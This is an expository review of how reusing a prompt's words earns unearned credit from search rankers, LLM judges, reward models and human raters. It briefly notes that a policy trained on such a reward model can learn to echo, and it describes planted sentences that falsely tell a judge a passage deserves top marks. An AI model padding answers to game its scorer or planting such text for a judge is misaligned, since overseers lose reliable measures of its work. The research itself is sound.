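# Echoing the user's wording as an unearned signal of relevance

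## What counts as echoing, and when the credit is unearned

Echoing is the reuse of a prompt's words in a text that a person or machine will score against that prompt. Search engines, exam raters and the automated graders that companies use to train language models all score texts this way, and the shared words can raise the score without telling the reader anything more. For example, the question "How long should I boil a large egg?" has four content words, the words that carry its subject rather than its grammar: long, boil, large and egg. The answer "It is important to consider how long a large egg should boil" repeats all four but gives no time, while "Ten minutes" answers the question without using any of them.

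### Overlap and unearned credit

Lexical overlap is the share of the prompt's content words that also appear in the text. "Ten minutes" contains none of the four, so it scores 0, and the longer sentence contains all four, so it scores 1. Overlap can also be measured on word sequences. The question contains seven pairs of adjacent words, from "how long" to "large egg", and the longer sentence reproduces three of them ("how long", "a large", "large egg"), which gives 3/7, or about 0.43. A verbatim copy of the question would score 1 on both measures, so counting sequences helps distinguish copied phrasing from words that happen to match.

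Some researchers divide the number of shared words by the number of words in the text instead of the prompt. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), a study of how search rankers behave, defines overlap as the proportion of the document's content words that appear in the query. If "important" and "consider" count as content words, the longer egg sentence then gets 4/6. The two measures differ more as texts grow. A page with a hundred content words that uses each of the four query words once scores 1 by the first measure and 0.04 by the second. The second is more informative for summaries, because three sentences copied whole from a long report contain only a few of the report's words, even though all of their own words come from it.

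Overlap is a property of a text. Unearned credit is a property of a scorer, meaning anything that rates a text against a prompt. Write J(x, y) for the score that scorer J gives to text y under prompt x, and let e(y) be the same text with words from the prompt added and no information added. Then

unearned credit = average of [ J(x, e(y)) − J(x, y) ]

over many prompts and texts. Suppose y is "Ten minutes" and e(y) puts the sentence about the importance of considering in front of it. If the scorer gives 2 to the bare answer and 3 to the padded one, that pair contributes 1 to the average. If both get the same score, it contributes nothing.

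This formula has the form of an average treatment effect, which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use in *RATE* to find out what reward models respond to. They explain why simply comparing the average scores of texts with and without an attribute is misleading. If the very negative texts in a set also have more typos, the average score of the positive texts minus that of the negative ones mixes sentiment with spelling, and the difference can be large even if the scorer ignores sentiment. Echoing has the same problem, since people who restate a question may also write more carefully. The formula therefore compares each text with an altered copy of itself. Reber and colleagues also point out that adding an attribute to texts that lack it can have a substantially different effect from removing it from texts that have it.

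Adding words to an answer can lower its score. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" and gave the single word "Rome" the highest final reward. Opening with "It is" lowered the score until the answer arrived. Those words are filler rather than echo, so the example is only limited evidence about echoing itself.

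### Why shared words are a clue, and how the clue fails

Overlap is worth looking at because texts on a subject share its vocabulary. In *A Statistical Approach to Mechanized Encoding and Searching of Literary Information* (1957), Luhn based a plan for searching documents by machine on this overlap. Luhn argued that writers pick the words most likely to produce the intended idea in a reader's mind, and that the more two records agree in their elements and in how those elements are distributed, the more likely they are to hold similar information. The plan called for a thesaurus that would group different words under common "notions", rather than matching raw words, because writers express the same idea in different terms.

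People differ a great deal in the words they choose for the same thing. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) cites experiments on computer commands in which the probability that two people would choose the same term for the same command was only 0.07 to 0.18. To get rid of a file, people tried "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" and "trash", among others. Low overlap with the user's wording is therefore weak evidence that a text is irrelevant.

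High overlap is better evidence of relevance, but only while writers choose their words to be understood. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 texts answer a question. The question's words appear in 18 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80, so a searcher who picks from the 26 texts with those words finds an answer 69% of the time. If writers learn that searchers choose this way and all 100 add the question's words, the searcher's chance falls to 20%, the same as picking at random. The texts are no worse than before, but the words no longer help a searcher tell which ones answer the question.

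A training method that reinforces the highest-scoring answers will reinforce echoing if the answers that echo score highest, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Prompts and scorers

What a writer can echo depends on the task. A search query is short enough to repeat in full in one sentence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, give two contrasting sentences for the query "do goldfish grow". One answers it without using "goldfish" or "grow", by stating that these orange cyprinids "continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan". The other mentions both words only as an example of words grouped together, and doesn't answer the query. A chatbot can restate a user's question as a preamble to its reply. A source document offers far more to echo, since someone summarizing it can copy entire sentences; a summary made only of copied sentences is called an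 extractive summary. Finally, a writer can echo a rubric, a list of written criteria for checking a response. If one criterion is that the response explains when to see a doctor, a response can state that it is important to know when to see a doctor without explaining when.

The scorers also differ. A human rater reads the text and applies guidelines, some of which explicitly address copying. ETS's *Writing Scoring Guide*, which covers two writing tasks in the TOEFL English test, assigns a 0 out of 5 to a response copied entirely from the prompt, and lists coherent language "mostly borrowed from the stimulus" as one feature of a response that scores 1. The test measures command of English, and borrowed sentences are poor evidence of that.

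A search ranker scores each document against a query, and the search engine sorts its results by score. Older rankers count matching words, while newer ones are neural networks trained on examples of relevant passages.

A reward model also returns a number, for a prompt and a response. Developers usually make one by further training a language model on preferences between responses. They use it to choose the best of several candidate responses, or to train another language model, the policy, to produce responses that score well. If the reward model overrates echoing, the policy can learn to echo, whereas a ranker with the same flaw puts a page too high in a list.

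An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares texts according to written instructions. The simplest prompt tested in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) consists of a grading scale, a query, a passage and a request for a number with no explanation.

The scale in that prompt comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation of search systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's human assessors grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage serves a query, and the grade is the passage's relevance label. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) gives the official definitions, which are shortened here, with egg passages added.

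| Label | Name | Meaning | Example for the egg question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | Devoted to the query, with the exact answer | "Boil a large egg for ten minutes." |
| 2 | Highly relevant | Some answer, but unclear or buried in other matter | An egg salad recipe that mentions ten-minute eggs halfway through |
| 1 | Related | Seems related, but does not answer | "It is important to consider how long a large egg should boil." |
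| 0 | Irrelevant | Nothing to do with the query | A guide to bicycle brakes |

The scale's definition of 1 fits the echoing sentence. When researchers need a yes or no, TREC's rule for passages counts 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not, so one point of unearned credit is enough to make the sentence count as relevant. For whole documents, which take the label of their best passage, 1 already counts as relevant, so the echoing sentence would qualify without any unearned credit. *UMBRELA* (2024), an open-source reproduction of the relevance assessor used at Microsoft's Bing, uses nearly the same four definitions in its prompt for an LLM judge, so the judge's labels are directly comparable with those of the NIST assessors.

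A false positive is a text that a scorer labels relevant, or credits with meeting a criterion, when the reference judgment rejects it. False positives were the most common error in the LLM labels that Alaofi and colleagues inspected by hand, and the passages often contained the query's words but nothing useful. The reference is usually a human judgment and can be wrong. For example, assessors who find a better passage halfway through may grade the rest more harshly.

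### Effects that resemble echoing

Agreement with a user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy, often occurs with echoing, but each can occur without the other, so a scorer could reward one and not the other. Suppose the user adds, "I think four minutes will hard-boil it." The reply "Yes, that's right" agrees without repeating any of the user's content words, while "Four minutes will not hard-boil a large egg" repeats most of them and disagrees.

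Length is harder to separate from echoing, because adding echoed words also makes a text longer. To test length separately, Yu and colleagues had a language model summarize and expand passages while keeping the meaning, then had four LLM judges grade them again. All four judges gave the summaries lower labels. Expansion tended to raise the labels of passages that had started low, and sometimes lowered those of highly relevant ones. So if adding ten words from the prompt raises a score, the fair comparison is with adding ten words from elsewhere.

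The length of a text does not reliably indicate how close it is to the question. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) includes three responses to one multiple-choice question in which the text before the answer was 23, 144 and 4 words long and scored 0.896, 0.831 and 0.310, respectively, for similarity to the question. All three led to the correct answer. The scores are based on embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, rather than a count of shared words, and the examples are hand-picked illustrations.

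Planted instructions are text addressed to the judge. In one experiment Alaofi and colleagues scattered query words through irrelevant passages; in another they put a sentence in front stating that the passage "is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer". Only the sentence is a planted instruction, because it includes a false claim about the grade the passage deserves. The categories overlap, though, because the sentence also echoes the rubric by copying its definition of a 3. Most of the larger models resisted the planted sentence better than they resisted the query words, which is a practical reason to test the two separately.

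### When repetition earns its credit

Credit for echoing is unearned only when the echoed words add no information, and repetition often does add some. Hospitals, for example, train staff to repeat orders. In an example from *Tool*, a page on the "check-back" from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a physician orders amoxicillin by telephone, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days. The nurse reads all of it back, and the physician confirms. The nurse repeats almost all of the physician's words and adds nothing about amoxicillin, but the physician learns that the order was heard correctly. A chatbot that restates an ambiguous request before starting a long task can likewise let the user check that it understood.

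In ordinary conversation, too, a shared term marks a shared understanding, and a change of term can sound like a correction. Brennan describes experiments in which pairs of people who could not see each other had to put matching picture cards in order. When the cards included several dogs or fish, the players needed longer descriptions. Later, when only one of each remained and "dog" would have been enough, they still used the terms they had settled on 46 to 52% of the time. When users asked what college someone attended and a computer system replied about the "school", 37% switched to the system's word at the next opportunity in a text version of the experiment, and 58% did in a speech version.

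Exact terms matter in written explanation too. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* warns that different terms for one concept can confuse readers, and advises a writer who starts with "senior citizens" to keep using it. The guide also advises against saying the same thing twice, as in "due and payable", which it shortens to "due".

An answer may also echo the question because it quotes a source. If someone asks whether a warranty covers water damage, the best answer may be the clause itself, which will probably contain the words "warranty", "covers", "water" and "damage". Quoting it lets the reader check the answer. In search, MacAvaney and colleagues note that exact matches are desirable for navigational queries, where the user wants to reach a particular page, while someone asking a question expects elaboration.

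Whether an echo earns credit can depend on the setting, even in the egg example. "A large egg should boil for ten minutes" repeats three of the four content words in the cook's question. As a reply, it adds no information to "Ten minutes", so any extra credit for it is unearned. But in a search index, where the passage was written before anyone asked, the full sentence is much better because "Ten minutes" on its own could be about anything.

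## Matching query words in search ranking

### How BM25 scores shared words

Many search systems rank documents with BM25, a formula that adds up points for the query words a document contains. It grew out of research that Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others did in the 1970s and 1980s. Systems still use it, often alongside a neural ranker, because it is good at matching exact names and identifiers, as *ConTra* (2026) notes in describing current practice. The score of a document D for a query Q is

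score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k1 + 1) / [ f(t) + k1 × (1 − b + b × L/A) ]

The sum runs over the terms t in the query. Here f(t) is the number of times t occurs in the document, L is the document's length in words, and A is the average document length in the collection. Whoever sets up the system chooses k1, typically between 1.2 and 2, and b, typically between 0.5 and 0.8.

IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rarer words more weight. If n of the N documents in a collection contain a word, a common version of its weight is ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]. If 10,000 of a million pages contain "egg" and 1,000 contain "boil", the weights are about 4.6 for "egg" and 6.9 for "boil".

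The rest of the formula determines how much repeating a word adds to the score. In a document of average length, L/A is 1, and with k1 = 1.2 a term that occurs f times contributes its rarity weight multiplied by 2.2f / (f + 1.2). One occurrence contributes 1.0 times the weight, two contribute 1.375, three 1.57 and ten 1.96. The multiplier approaches 2.2 but never reaches it, and researchers call this levelling off saturation. The reasoning is that repeating a word is evidence of what a document is about, but after the first few occurrences, more repetition adds little evidence.

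The setting b controls the penalty for long documents. A long page may repeat a word because its author is wordy or because it covers more material, and b is a compromise between those two explanations. With b = 0.75, one occurrence in a document of twice the average length contributes 0.71 times the rarity weight, compared with 1.0 times in a document of average length.

Saturation limits the credit for repeating one word, but it does little to limit the credit for echoing a whole query. In an average-length page, ten occurrences of "egg" contribute about 9.0 points, while one "egg" and one "boil" contribute 11.5. A restated question contains every query term once, and the first occurrence of a term always adds the most to the score. "It is important to consider how long a large egg should boil" therefore gets points for all four content words, while "Ten minutes" gets none. BM25 also ignores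 word order, so the longer sentence would score the same with its words shuffled. The unearned credit can be calculated without an experiment, because adding a missing query word to an average-length page raises its score by that word's rarity weight, less a small loss for the extra length.

### Keyword stuffing on the web

In May 1996 the *Boston Herald* reported that some website operators were loading their pages with hundreds of irrelevant words so that search engines would list them among legitimate sites. Saturation, which gives less credit for each repetition of a word, offers little protection against this because a page with hundreds of different words can still earn credit for the first occurrence of each one, across hundreds of different queries.

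Search engines responded by giving weight to outside evidence, such as links from other sites, and by demoting or removing pages they caught. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German website for using doorway pages, which are full of search phrases and exist only to rank well. In 2009 Google said that its web ranking ignored the keywords tag, a field in which publishers could list a page's subjects. Stuffing lost most of its effect on the large web engines. A search tool for a company's own files usually has fewer outside signals and depends much more on the text itself.

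### How embedding retrievers and rerankers score a passage

Word matching also misses answers that use other words. Embedding retrievers deal with this by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and rerankers then take a closer look at the best candidates. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) outlines the usual two-stage arrangement, which works as follows:

1. Before any query arrives, the retriever converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. With BGE-M3, the embedding model that *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) uses as a baseline, the list has 1,024 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length 1.
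2. When a query arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector of the same kind.
3. For each passage, the retriever multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The total is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and it is 1 when they point the same way.
4. The passages with the highest totals, perhaps 50 of them, go to the reranker. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, takes the query and one passage joined into a single text and outputs a relevance score.
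5. The three to five passages with the highest scores go to the user, or to a language model that will write an answer from them.

The first stage scores each passage by how close its vector is to the question's vector. The passage's vector is fixed before anyone asks the question, and no step checks whether the passage answers it. Developers train embedding models to place queries close to relevant passages, so closeness is usually a good guide. But if a model converts queries and passages in exactly the same way, a passage that contains only the question has a cosine of 1, the highest score possible.

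A cross-encoder processes the question and the passage together, so it could in principle give a low score to a passage about boiling eggs that never mentions a time. Whether it does depends on the examples of relevant and irrelevant passages it was trained on. If the relevant ones usually share the query's words, the model can fit those examples partly by matching words. A reranker also only reorders what the retriever found, so one of the 50 candidates comes first even if none of them contains an answer.

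A document that repeats the query's words can outrank one that answers the query, even if nobody has stuffed it with keywords. In *From Association to Causation*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched a company's collection of 471 documents for how to assess the security of cross-border data transfer. The national guideline on that subject came sixth. A commentary on data rules for the car industry made the top five because it used "data", "cross-border", "security" and "assessment" more often. The guideline had those words mainly in its section titles and described the procedure in other terms. On a small test collection built to reproduce the problem, BGE-M3 put the right document at an average rank of 2.88, and adding a trained cross-encoder improved that only to 2.63. Liu and colleagues' proposed rescoring method reached 1.25 there, but did worse than plain similarity on three public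 benchmarks.

Neural methods still beat BM25 in most comparisons. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), the smallest Qwen3 embedding model scored higher than BM25 on 12 of 14 search datasets. BM25 led narrowly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages, and by 0.442 to 0.238 on Touché, a collection of arguments. Adding a reranker can make BM25's results worse. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested 1,656 queries about *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba. A small MiniLM reranker lowered the quality of the top ten results, while the much larger BGE-Gemma improved it substantially.

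### Queries inserted into irrelevant passages

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, measured how much the query's words alone raise these models' relevance scores by inserting queries into unrelated passages. They tested five embedding retrievers, four rerankers and two LLM judges on queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks.

For each query, they drew five random passages from MS MARCO, the large collection of web passages that those tracks search. They also made five scrambled passages from random words, each the length of a random passage. They then added either the full query or its keywords (its content words) to these passages one to three times. None of the passages answers the query, so any credit they gain from the added words is unearned.

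The retrievers ranked each altered passage against the whole collection, and the rerankers ranked it against 100 passages that BM25 found for the query. The judges graded each passage by itself from 0 to 3. The table gives results for passages with the added words at the start. For retrievers and rerankers, each cell gives the percentage of passages that came first, then the percentage in the top five. For judges, it gives the percentage that got a 3, then the percentage that got a 2 or a 3.

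| Model | Query once, random passage | Query three times, random passage | Query three times, scrambled passage | Keywords three times, random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrievers** | | | | |
| BGE-base | 0.4 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 42.9 | 43.5 / 74.6 | 6.6 / 19.4 |
| BGE-large | 0.0 / 1.4 | 12.0 / 34.0 | 38.6 / 73.4 | 5.8 / 15.1 |
| E5, fine-tuned | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.4 / 46.8 | 22.7 / 53.4 | 9.1 / 31.8 |
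| E5, unsupervised | 6.8 / 18.4 | 14.6 / 37.5 | 47.8 / 72.2 | 4.9 / 13.2 |
| Arctic-base | 0.6 / 4.3 | 16.3 / 42.5 | 30.5 / 63.3 | 7.2 / 24.7 |
| **Rerankers** | | | | |
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 | 13.4 / 37.9 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 32.8 / 65.6 | 19.8 / 42.5 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 39.0 / 72.8 | 13.0 / 31.8 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 23.3 / 51.8 | 15.3 / 34.6 |
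| **LLM judges** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.6 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

With one copy of the query, MiniLM ranked 13.0% of the random passages first, while BGE-base ranked 0.4% first. An embedding retriever compresses the whole passage into one vector, so the unrelated text probably dilutes the query, whereas a cross-encoder can match the query to its copy directly. The results for the scrambled passages fit this explanation. Those passages have no coherent subject to pull the vector away from the query, and with three copies of the query, BGE-base ranked 43.5% of them first. Tamber and Lin suggest something similar, though they regard the reason as unclear.

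Further copies raised the rates for every retriever and reranker. First-place rates for BGE-base on random passages were 0.4% with one copy, 9.3% with two and 17.5% with three, so the second and third copies each added far more than the first. These rates don't rule out saturation in the underlying scores, because a passage's score might rise by the same amount with each copy, or by less, and pass those of competing passages only at the second copy.

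The full query was more effective than its keywords alone, a difference that would matter little under BM25. The neural models may be sensitive to word order, but the full query also adds more text, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. When scrambled passages contained three copies of the query, MonoT5-large ranked 39.0% of them first, compared with 32.8% for the smaller MonoT5-base, while BGE-large did somewhat better than BGE-base.

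Both judges almost always rejected the same passages. GPT-4o gave no passage a 2 or a 3 when the query was at the start, no matter how many times it was repeated. The one clear exception was Llama-3.1, which gave at least a 2 to 22.3% of scrambled passages with the keywords at the end. Alaofi and colleagues did find other judges easier to fool. Grades and ranks are not directly comparable, because a passage can rank first without being good. Still, these results are evidence that a language model with written grading instructions can discount echoed words that a trained ranker rewards.

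Tamber and Lin also inserted random sentences into relevant passages. GPT-4o still rated 53.2% of these passages a 3 and 97.9% at least a 2. Tamber and Lin consider this a serious vulnerability, but it has little to do with echoing. The relevant text was still in the passage, and TREC's definition of a 2 allows for an answer buried in other text, so many of those 2s may be correct.

The insertions were crude, and a classifier that Tamber and Lin trained to spot altered passages missed at most 2.2% of the inserted queries and keywords in any collection they tried. Query words worked into fluent sentences would be harder to detect, and the experiment does not measure how much they would raise a passage's relevance score.

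### Matching names against passages that hold the answer

The query's words can raise the ranking of even a random passage, but a more common problem is a passage on the right subject that lacks the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built document pairs to test this problem from Re-DocRED, a dataset that marks facts in Wikipedia articles and the sentences that state them. They turned the facts into questions such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" and compared retrievers' scores on 250 pairs in each test.

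One test compared documents that differed only in the form of a name. For "When was Seyhun born?", both documents gave the date of birth, but one called the architect "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". All six embedding retrievers scored the exact match higher on average, with t-statistics (the average score difference divided by its standard error) between 13.3 and 17.2. Anything above 1.97 was significant at the 5% level. The preference was therefore very consistent, but t-statistics do not measure its size.

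Another test kept the sentence with the answer and added two sentences from the same article. Scores were higher when the added sentences named the subject of the question again. This raised scores less than matching the name form, using a short document or placing the answer early.

Combining several of these effects produced the most striking result. In the game example, the document without the answer gave the title twice in quotation marks and then stated that Assassin's Creed Unity "received mixed reviews upon its release". The other document had a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, placed between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. A retriever that picked at random would choose the document with the answer half the time. Contriever chose it in 0.4% of pairs and Dragon+ in 1.2%. Two designs that use more computing resources did only slightly better. ColBERT, which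 stores a vector for every token instead of one per passage, reached 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a larger model trained for searches that require reasoning, reached 8.0%.

Those figures overstate the effect of matching words alone, because the document without the answer was also much shorter, had the title at the beginning and contained nothing off topic. When Fayyaz and colleagues changed only the opening sentence, so that both documents named the subject and one also gave the answer, the Dragon models clearly favored the document with the answer, but a version of Contriever trained without relevance labels favored the one without it. Matching words also contributed to fewer ordinary retrieval errors than length did. In a preliminary look at 60 such errors, long documents figured in 33, mismatched names in 11 and repetition in 6, with some errors counted more than once.

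The retriever's choice of document strongly affects whether a language model answers correctly. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it had the document containing the answer. With the document that retrievers preferred, it was slightly less accurate than with no document at all.

### Tests of newer retrievers

Most of the models in these two studies date from before 2025. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, tested two more recent ones, Google's gemini-embedding-001 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For each of 500 mathematics problems, the models had to search a collection of 117,088 for a problem with the same mathematics in different words. The collection also contained near-copies with different mathematics, such as a problem identical except for one flipped inequality sign.

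With light rewording, the Google model ranked the right problem first for 12.2% of queries and the Qwen model for 8.6%, though both had it in the top ten more than 95% of the time. With heavy rewording, neither ever ranked it first. In 95.2% to 99.8% of the failures, depending on the model and the amount of rewording, the top-ranked problem shared more wording with the query than the right one did. This is mostly because the collection included near-copies meant to mislead a retriever that follows wording. The result shows that current models can still be misled this way, but not how often it happens in ordinary searches.

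In a second test, without such traps, Rashid and Kellis gave the retrievers a household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and asked them to find a record of the same kind of task among 336 records. When any object counted, the two models succeeded about 75% of the time. When the record had to involve a different object, they succeeded 17.8% and 15.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for random choice. Much of their apparent ability to recognize the task came from the object's name.

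Rashid and Kellis then re-sorted the top ten results for each query by how closely their wording matched the query. This improved the results for household tasks, where shared words were still useful evidence, but worsened them for lightly reworded mathematics problems, which the test's designers had written so that shared words would mislead.

Some evidence suggests that better retrievers depend less on wording. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested whether changes in word overlap or in similarity of meaning better predicted success in searches for classical Arabic poems. Word overlap was the better predictor only for BM25. Among nine embedding models on one dataset, the more capable ones followed word overlap less (correlation −0.73), but this pattern did not appear on a second dataset.

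A model that relies less on the query's words may instead rely on the words of an answer it predicts. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers, including a Qwen3 model, and found that passages scored higher when they named an answer that the model itself rated as likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relationship. For example, a search for Dante's birthplace could favor a passage about his exile from Florence because it names the right city, even though it doesn't mention his birth.

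## How human assessors and searchers respond to repeated words

Researchers train rankers on passages that people have marked as relevant, and check LLM judges against human labels. If people give unearned credit for echoing, a scorer trained on their labels can learn to do the same, and comparing it with those labels will not reveal the error.

People could overrate text that repeats the query's words for at least three reasons. Looking for those words takes less effort than reading for an answer. Someone who doesn't know the subject may have little else to judge by. And people may like having their own words repeated to them. More time would help a hurried assessor, but not one who doesn't understand the passage. Liking the repetition should mainly affect searchers and chatbot users, because they wrote the words being repeated. Paid assessors usually grade against a query someone else wrote,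 and many of the people who compare summaries or chatbot replies for training data also work from someone else's words.

### Assessors who don't know the subject

The most direct evidence on how lack of expertise affects assessors comes from *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008), which compared experts with "generalist" evaluators on programming and biomedical queries that require specialist knowledge. The generalists gave shallower, less accurate ratings and disagreed about what the queries meant significantly more often than the experts did. They often appeared to give up and rely on surface features such as matching keywords.

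Suppose someone searches for "python gil release during io". A programmer will recognize a question about whether Python releases an internal lock while a program waits for data. A generalist may see only five terms to look for, and an unanswered forum post asking the same question contains all five.

Generalists' reliance on keywords is inferred from how they rated ordinary search results. Kinney and colleagues did not compare copies of the same page with and without the keywords, so their study does not measure how much a matching word adds to a rating. The generalists could also have rated results inaccurately for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the query.

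The people who produce relevance labels vary considerably in expertise. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups. Gold-standard judges are task experts who created the search topics, silver-standard judges are task experts who did not create the topics, and bronze-standard judges are not task experts and did not create the topics. The groups agreed poorly on relevance. Swapping one group's labels for another's produced small but consistent differences in the scores and rankings of search systems, and Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze-standard judges may not be an adequate substitute. The comparison covers all kinds of disagreement, so it does not show how much repeated words contributed.

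NIST's trained assessors gave a 2 or a 3 to about a third of the 4,222 passages studied by Alaofi and colleagues. The study divides the passages into four groups, by whether the assessors and a given language model counted them as relevant, and reports the average share of the query's words that appeared in each group's passages. Combining the groups for GPT-4o, weighted by size, gives a rough comparison: about 73% for the passages the assessors accepted and 72% for those they rejected. The same calculation with GPT-4's groups gives 73% for both. The share of query words was therefore almost no help in predicting an assessor's label for these passages.

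That doesn't prove the assessors ignored the words. The study included only passages that at least one of seven search systems had ranked in its top ten. A passage with few of the query's words probably got there because a neural system scored its meaning as close to the query, which is itself a sign of relevance. This selection could hide a modest preference for matching words. Still, assessors who mostly counted words would have produced a much larger gap.

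### Scanning to save effort

Even experts may skim the documents they judge. In *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) tracked participants' eye movements in a laboratory as they judged documents, and collected the passages that participants marked as relevant. They describe reading in two stages, in which readers first form a preliminary judgment and then continue with it in mind.

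When Li and colleagues built models to predict where readers would look, features unrelated to the query worked better than features that depended on it. They concluded that readers direct their attention using many signals other than query terms. This counts against the idea that people judge relevance mainly by looking for the query's words. It is weaker evidence about the relevance grades people give, since a reader can notice a matching word at a glance and weigh it heavily, or study one for several seconds and decide it is irrelevant.

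People paid to judge relevance have a reason to skim. In *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, Han, Maddalena and colleagues (2020) interviewed and surveyed experienced workers on crowdsourcing platforms, and recorded clicks, keystrokes and keyboard shortcuts while workers judged documents. Workers often used patterns of shortcuts that sped up the task, and the efficient ones earned a higher hourly wage as a result. Strategies and judgment quality both varied with experience.

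A worker can save time in such a task by using the browser's find command to search a long page for "boil", reading the sentences around each match and ignoring the rest. This is a sensible way to find an answer that uses the query's words, but it would miss "leave it in simmering water for ten minutes". It leads to unearned credit only if the worker counts the match itself as evidence, without reading enough to see whether the sentence answers the question. Faster work alone therefore doesn't show that echoing raises a worker's labels.

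Alaofi et al. cite studies by Kinney et al., Li et al. and Han et al. as evidence that word matching affects people as well as language models. The Kinney study supports this claim for generalists on specialist queries. The other two support it much less. In one, query terms were a relatively poor guide to attention, and the other is mainly about how workers save time.

There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests how human assessors respond to repeated query words. Such a test would give them two copies of an irrelevant passage, one with an added sentence containing the query's words and one with an equally long sentence that doesn't contain them. Yu and colleagues added sentences containing the query's words to the start of passages that human assessors had already rejected, but they asked only language models to grade the altered versions. In a talk about their word-insertion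 tests, Alaofi and colleagues listed as an open question whether people, particularly crowd workers, could be fooled too.

### Clicks on search results

Searchers decide what to click before reading the page, based on a caption that usually consists of a title, a short extract called a snippet, and a web address. Search companies can use these clicks as evidence of relevance, so a caption that attracts clicks by repeating the query could raise the page's ranking even if the page is no better than the others.

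The main difficulty in studying this is that people click more on results near the top, and results are ranked by estimated relevance. In *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007) searched a commercial search engine's logs for pairs of neighboring results in which the lower one received more clicks. Position favors the upper result, so something else must have drawn people to the lower one. Comparing the captions suggested that the presence of all the query's terms, a readable snippet and the length of the web address influenced clicks.

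However, the lower page may also have been better. If someone searches for "boil large egg", a page called "How to boil a large egg" may attract more clicks than "Kitchen basics" because it is more useful to the searcher, as its title correctly indicates. Logs of ordinary searches do not separate the appeal of a caption from the relevance of its page.

Yue, Patel and Roehrig (2010), in *Beyond Position Bias*, came closer to separating them. They ran their experiments on Google, which showed matching query words in bold, and used the amount of bold text to measure how attractive a caption was. They swapped neighboring results at random to remove the effect of position, and used human relevance ratings to account for differences between the pages.

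Suppose raters consider two pages equally relevant, and each appears above the other half the time. If the page with more bold words in its title gets 60 of every 100 clicks, neither position nor rated relevance explains its lead. Yue and colleagues found substantial evidence of such a bias toward results with more attractive titles.

This is better evidence than the log comparison, but the pages in each pair still had different content. Two pages with the same rating can differ in ways the rating scale doesn't capture, and a title with more matching words may correctly signal a closer fit. Matching words could also have influenced the raters, in which case adjusting for their ratings would remove part of the effect and make the bias look smaller than it was. Bold type also attracts the eye regardless of the words. Separating the effect of bold type from that of matching words would require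 showing the same title with and without bold type, and then with the matching words replaced by synonyms.

### Repeating a customer's order

In conversation, people may reward repetition because they like it. In *Mimicry for Money* (2003), Van Baaren, Holland and colleagues had a waitress repeat some customers' orders word for word. Those customers tipped more than customers whose orders she did not repeat exactly. A second experiment also measured her tips beforehand. Repeating orders raised tips above that baseline, so the difference was not just a penalty for avoiding the customer's words.

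The customers may have tipped more because they felt reassured, though, since an exact repeat confirms the order. How far the experiment rules this out depends on what the waitress said to the other customers. *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026), a thesis on chatbots that match their users' language, describes the alternative as paraphrasing. A paraphrase also shows understanding, so a difference in tips would be harder to explain by reassurance alone. But a paraphrase is a less exact check, since a reply like "two coffees, coming up" doesn't confirm that one of them should have oat milk.

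The waitress also necessarily knew which orders she was repeating, and she may have been warmer or more attentive with those customers. A cleaner test would show every customer the correct order on a screen before the waitress spoke. If exact repetition still raised tips, the reason could hardly be that it showed she had understood.

Other experiments suggest that repetition deserves some of the credit it gets. In one, people worked with a chatbot to solve a map game. Half used a version that adopted their words, and half used one that avoided them. Matching words significantly improved success. McMahon also cites an experiment by Spillner and Wenig (2021) in which users of a chatbot that matched their language reported less frustration and a lighter workload. Keeping the user's term avoids the confusion that a change of term can cause, so it is reasonable to rate it higher.

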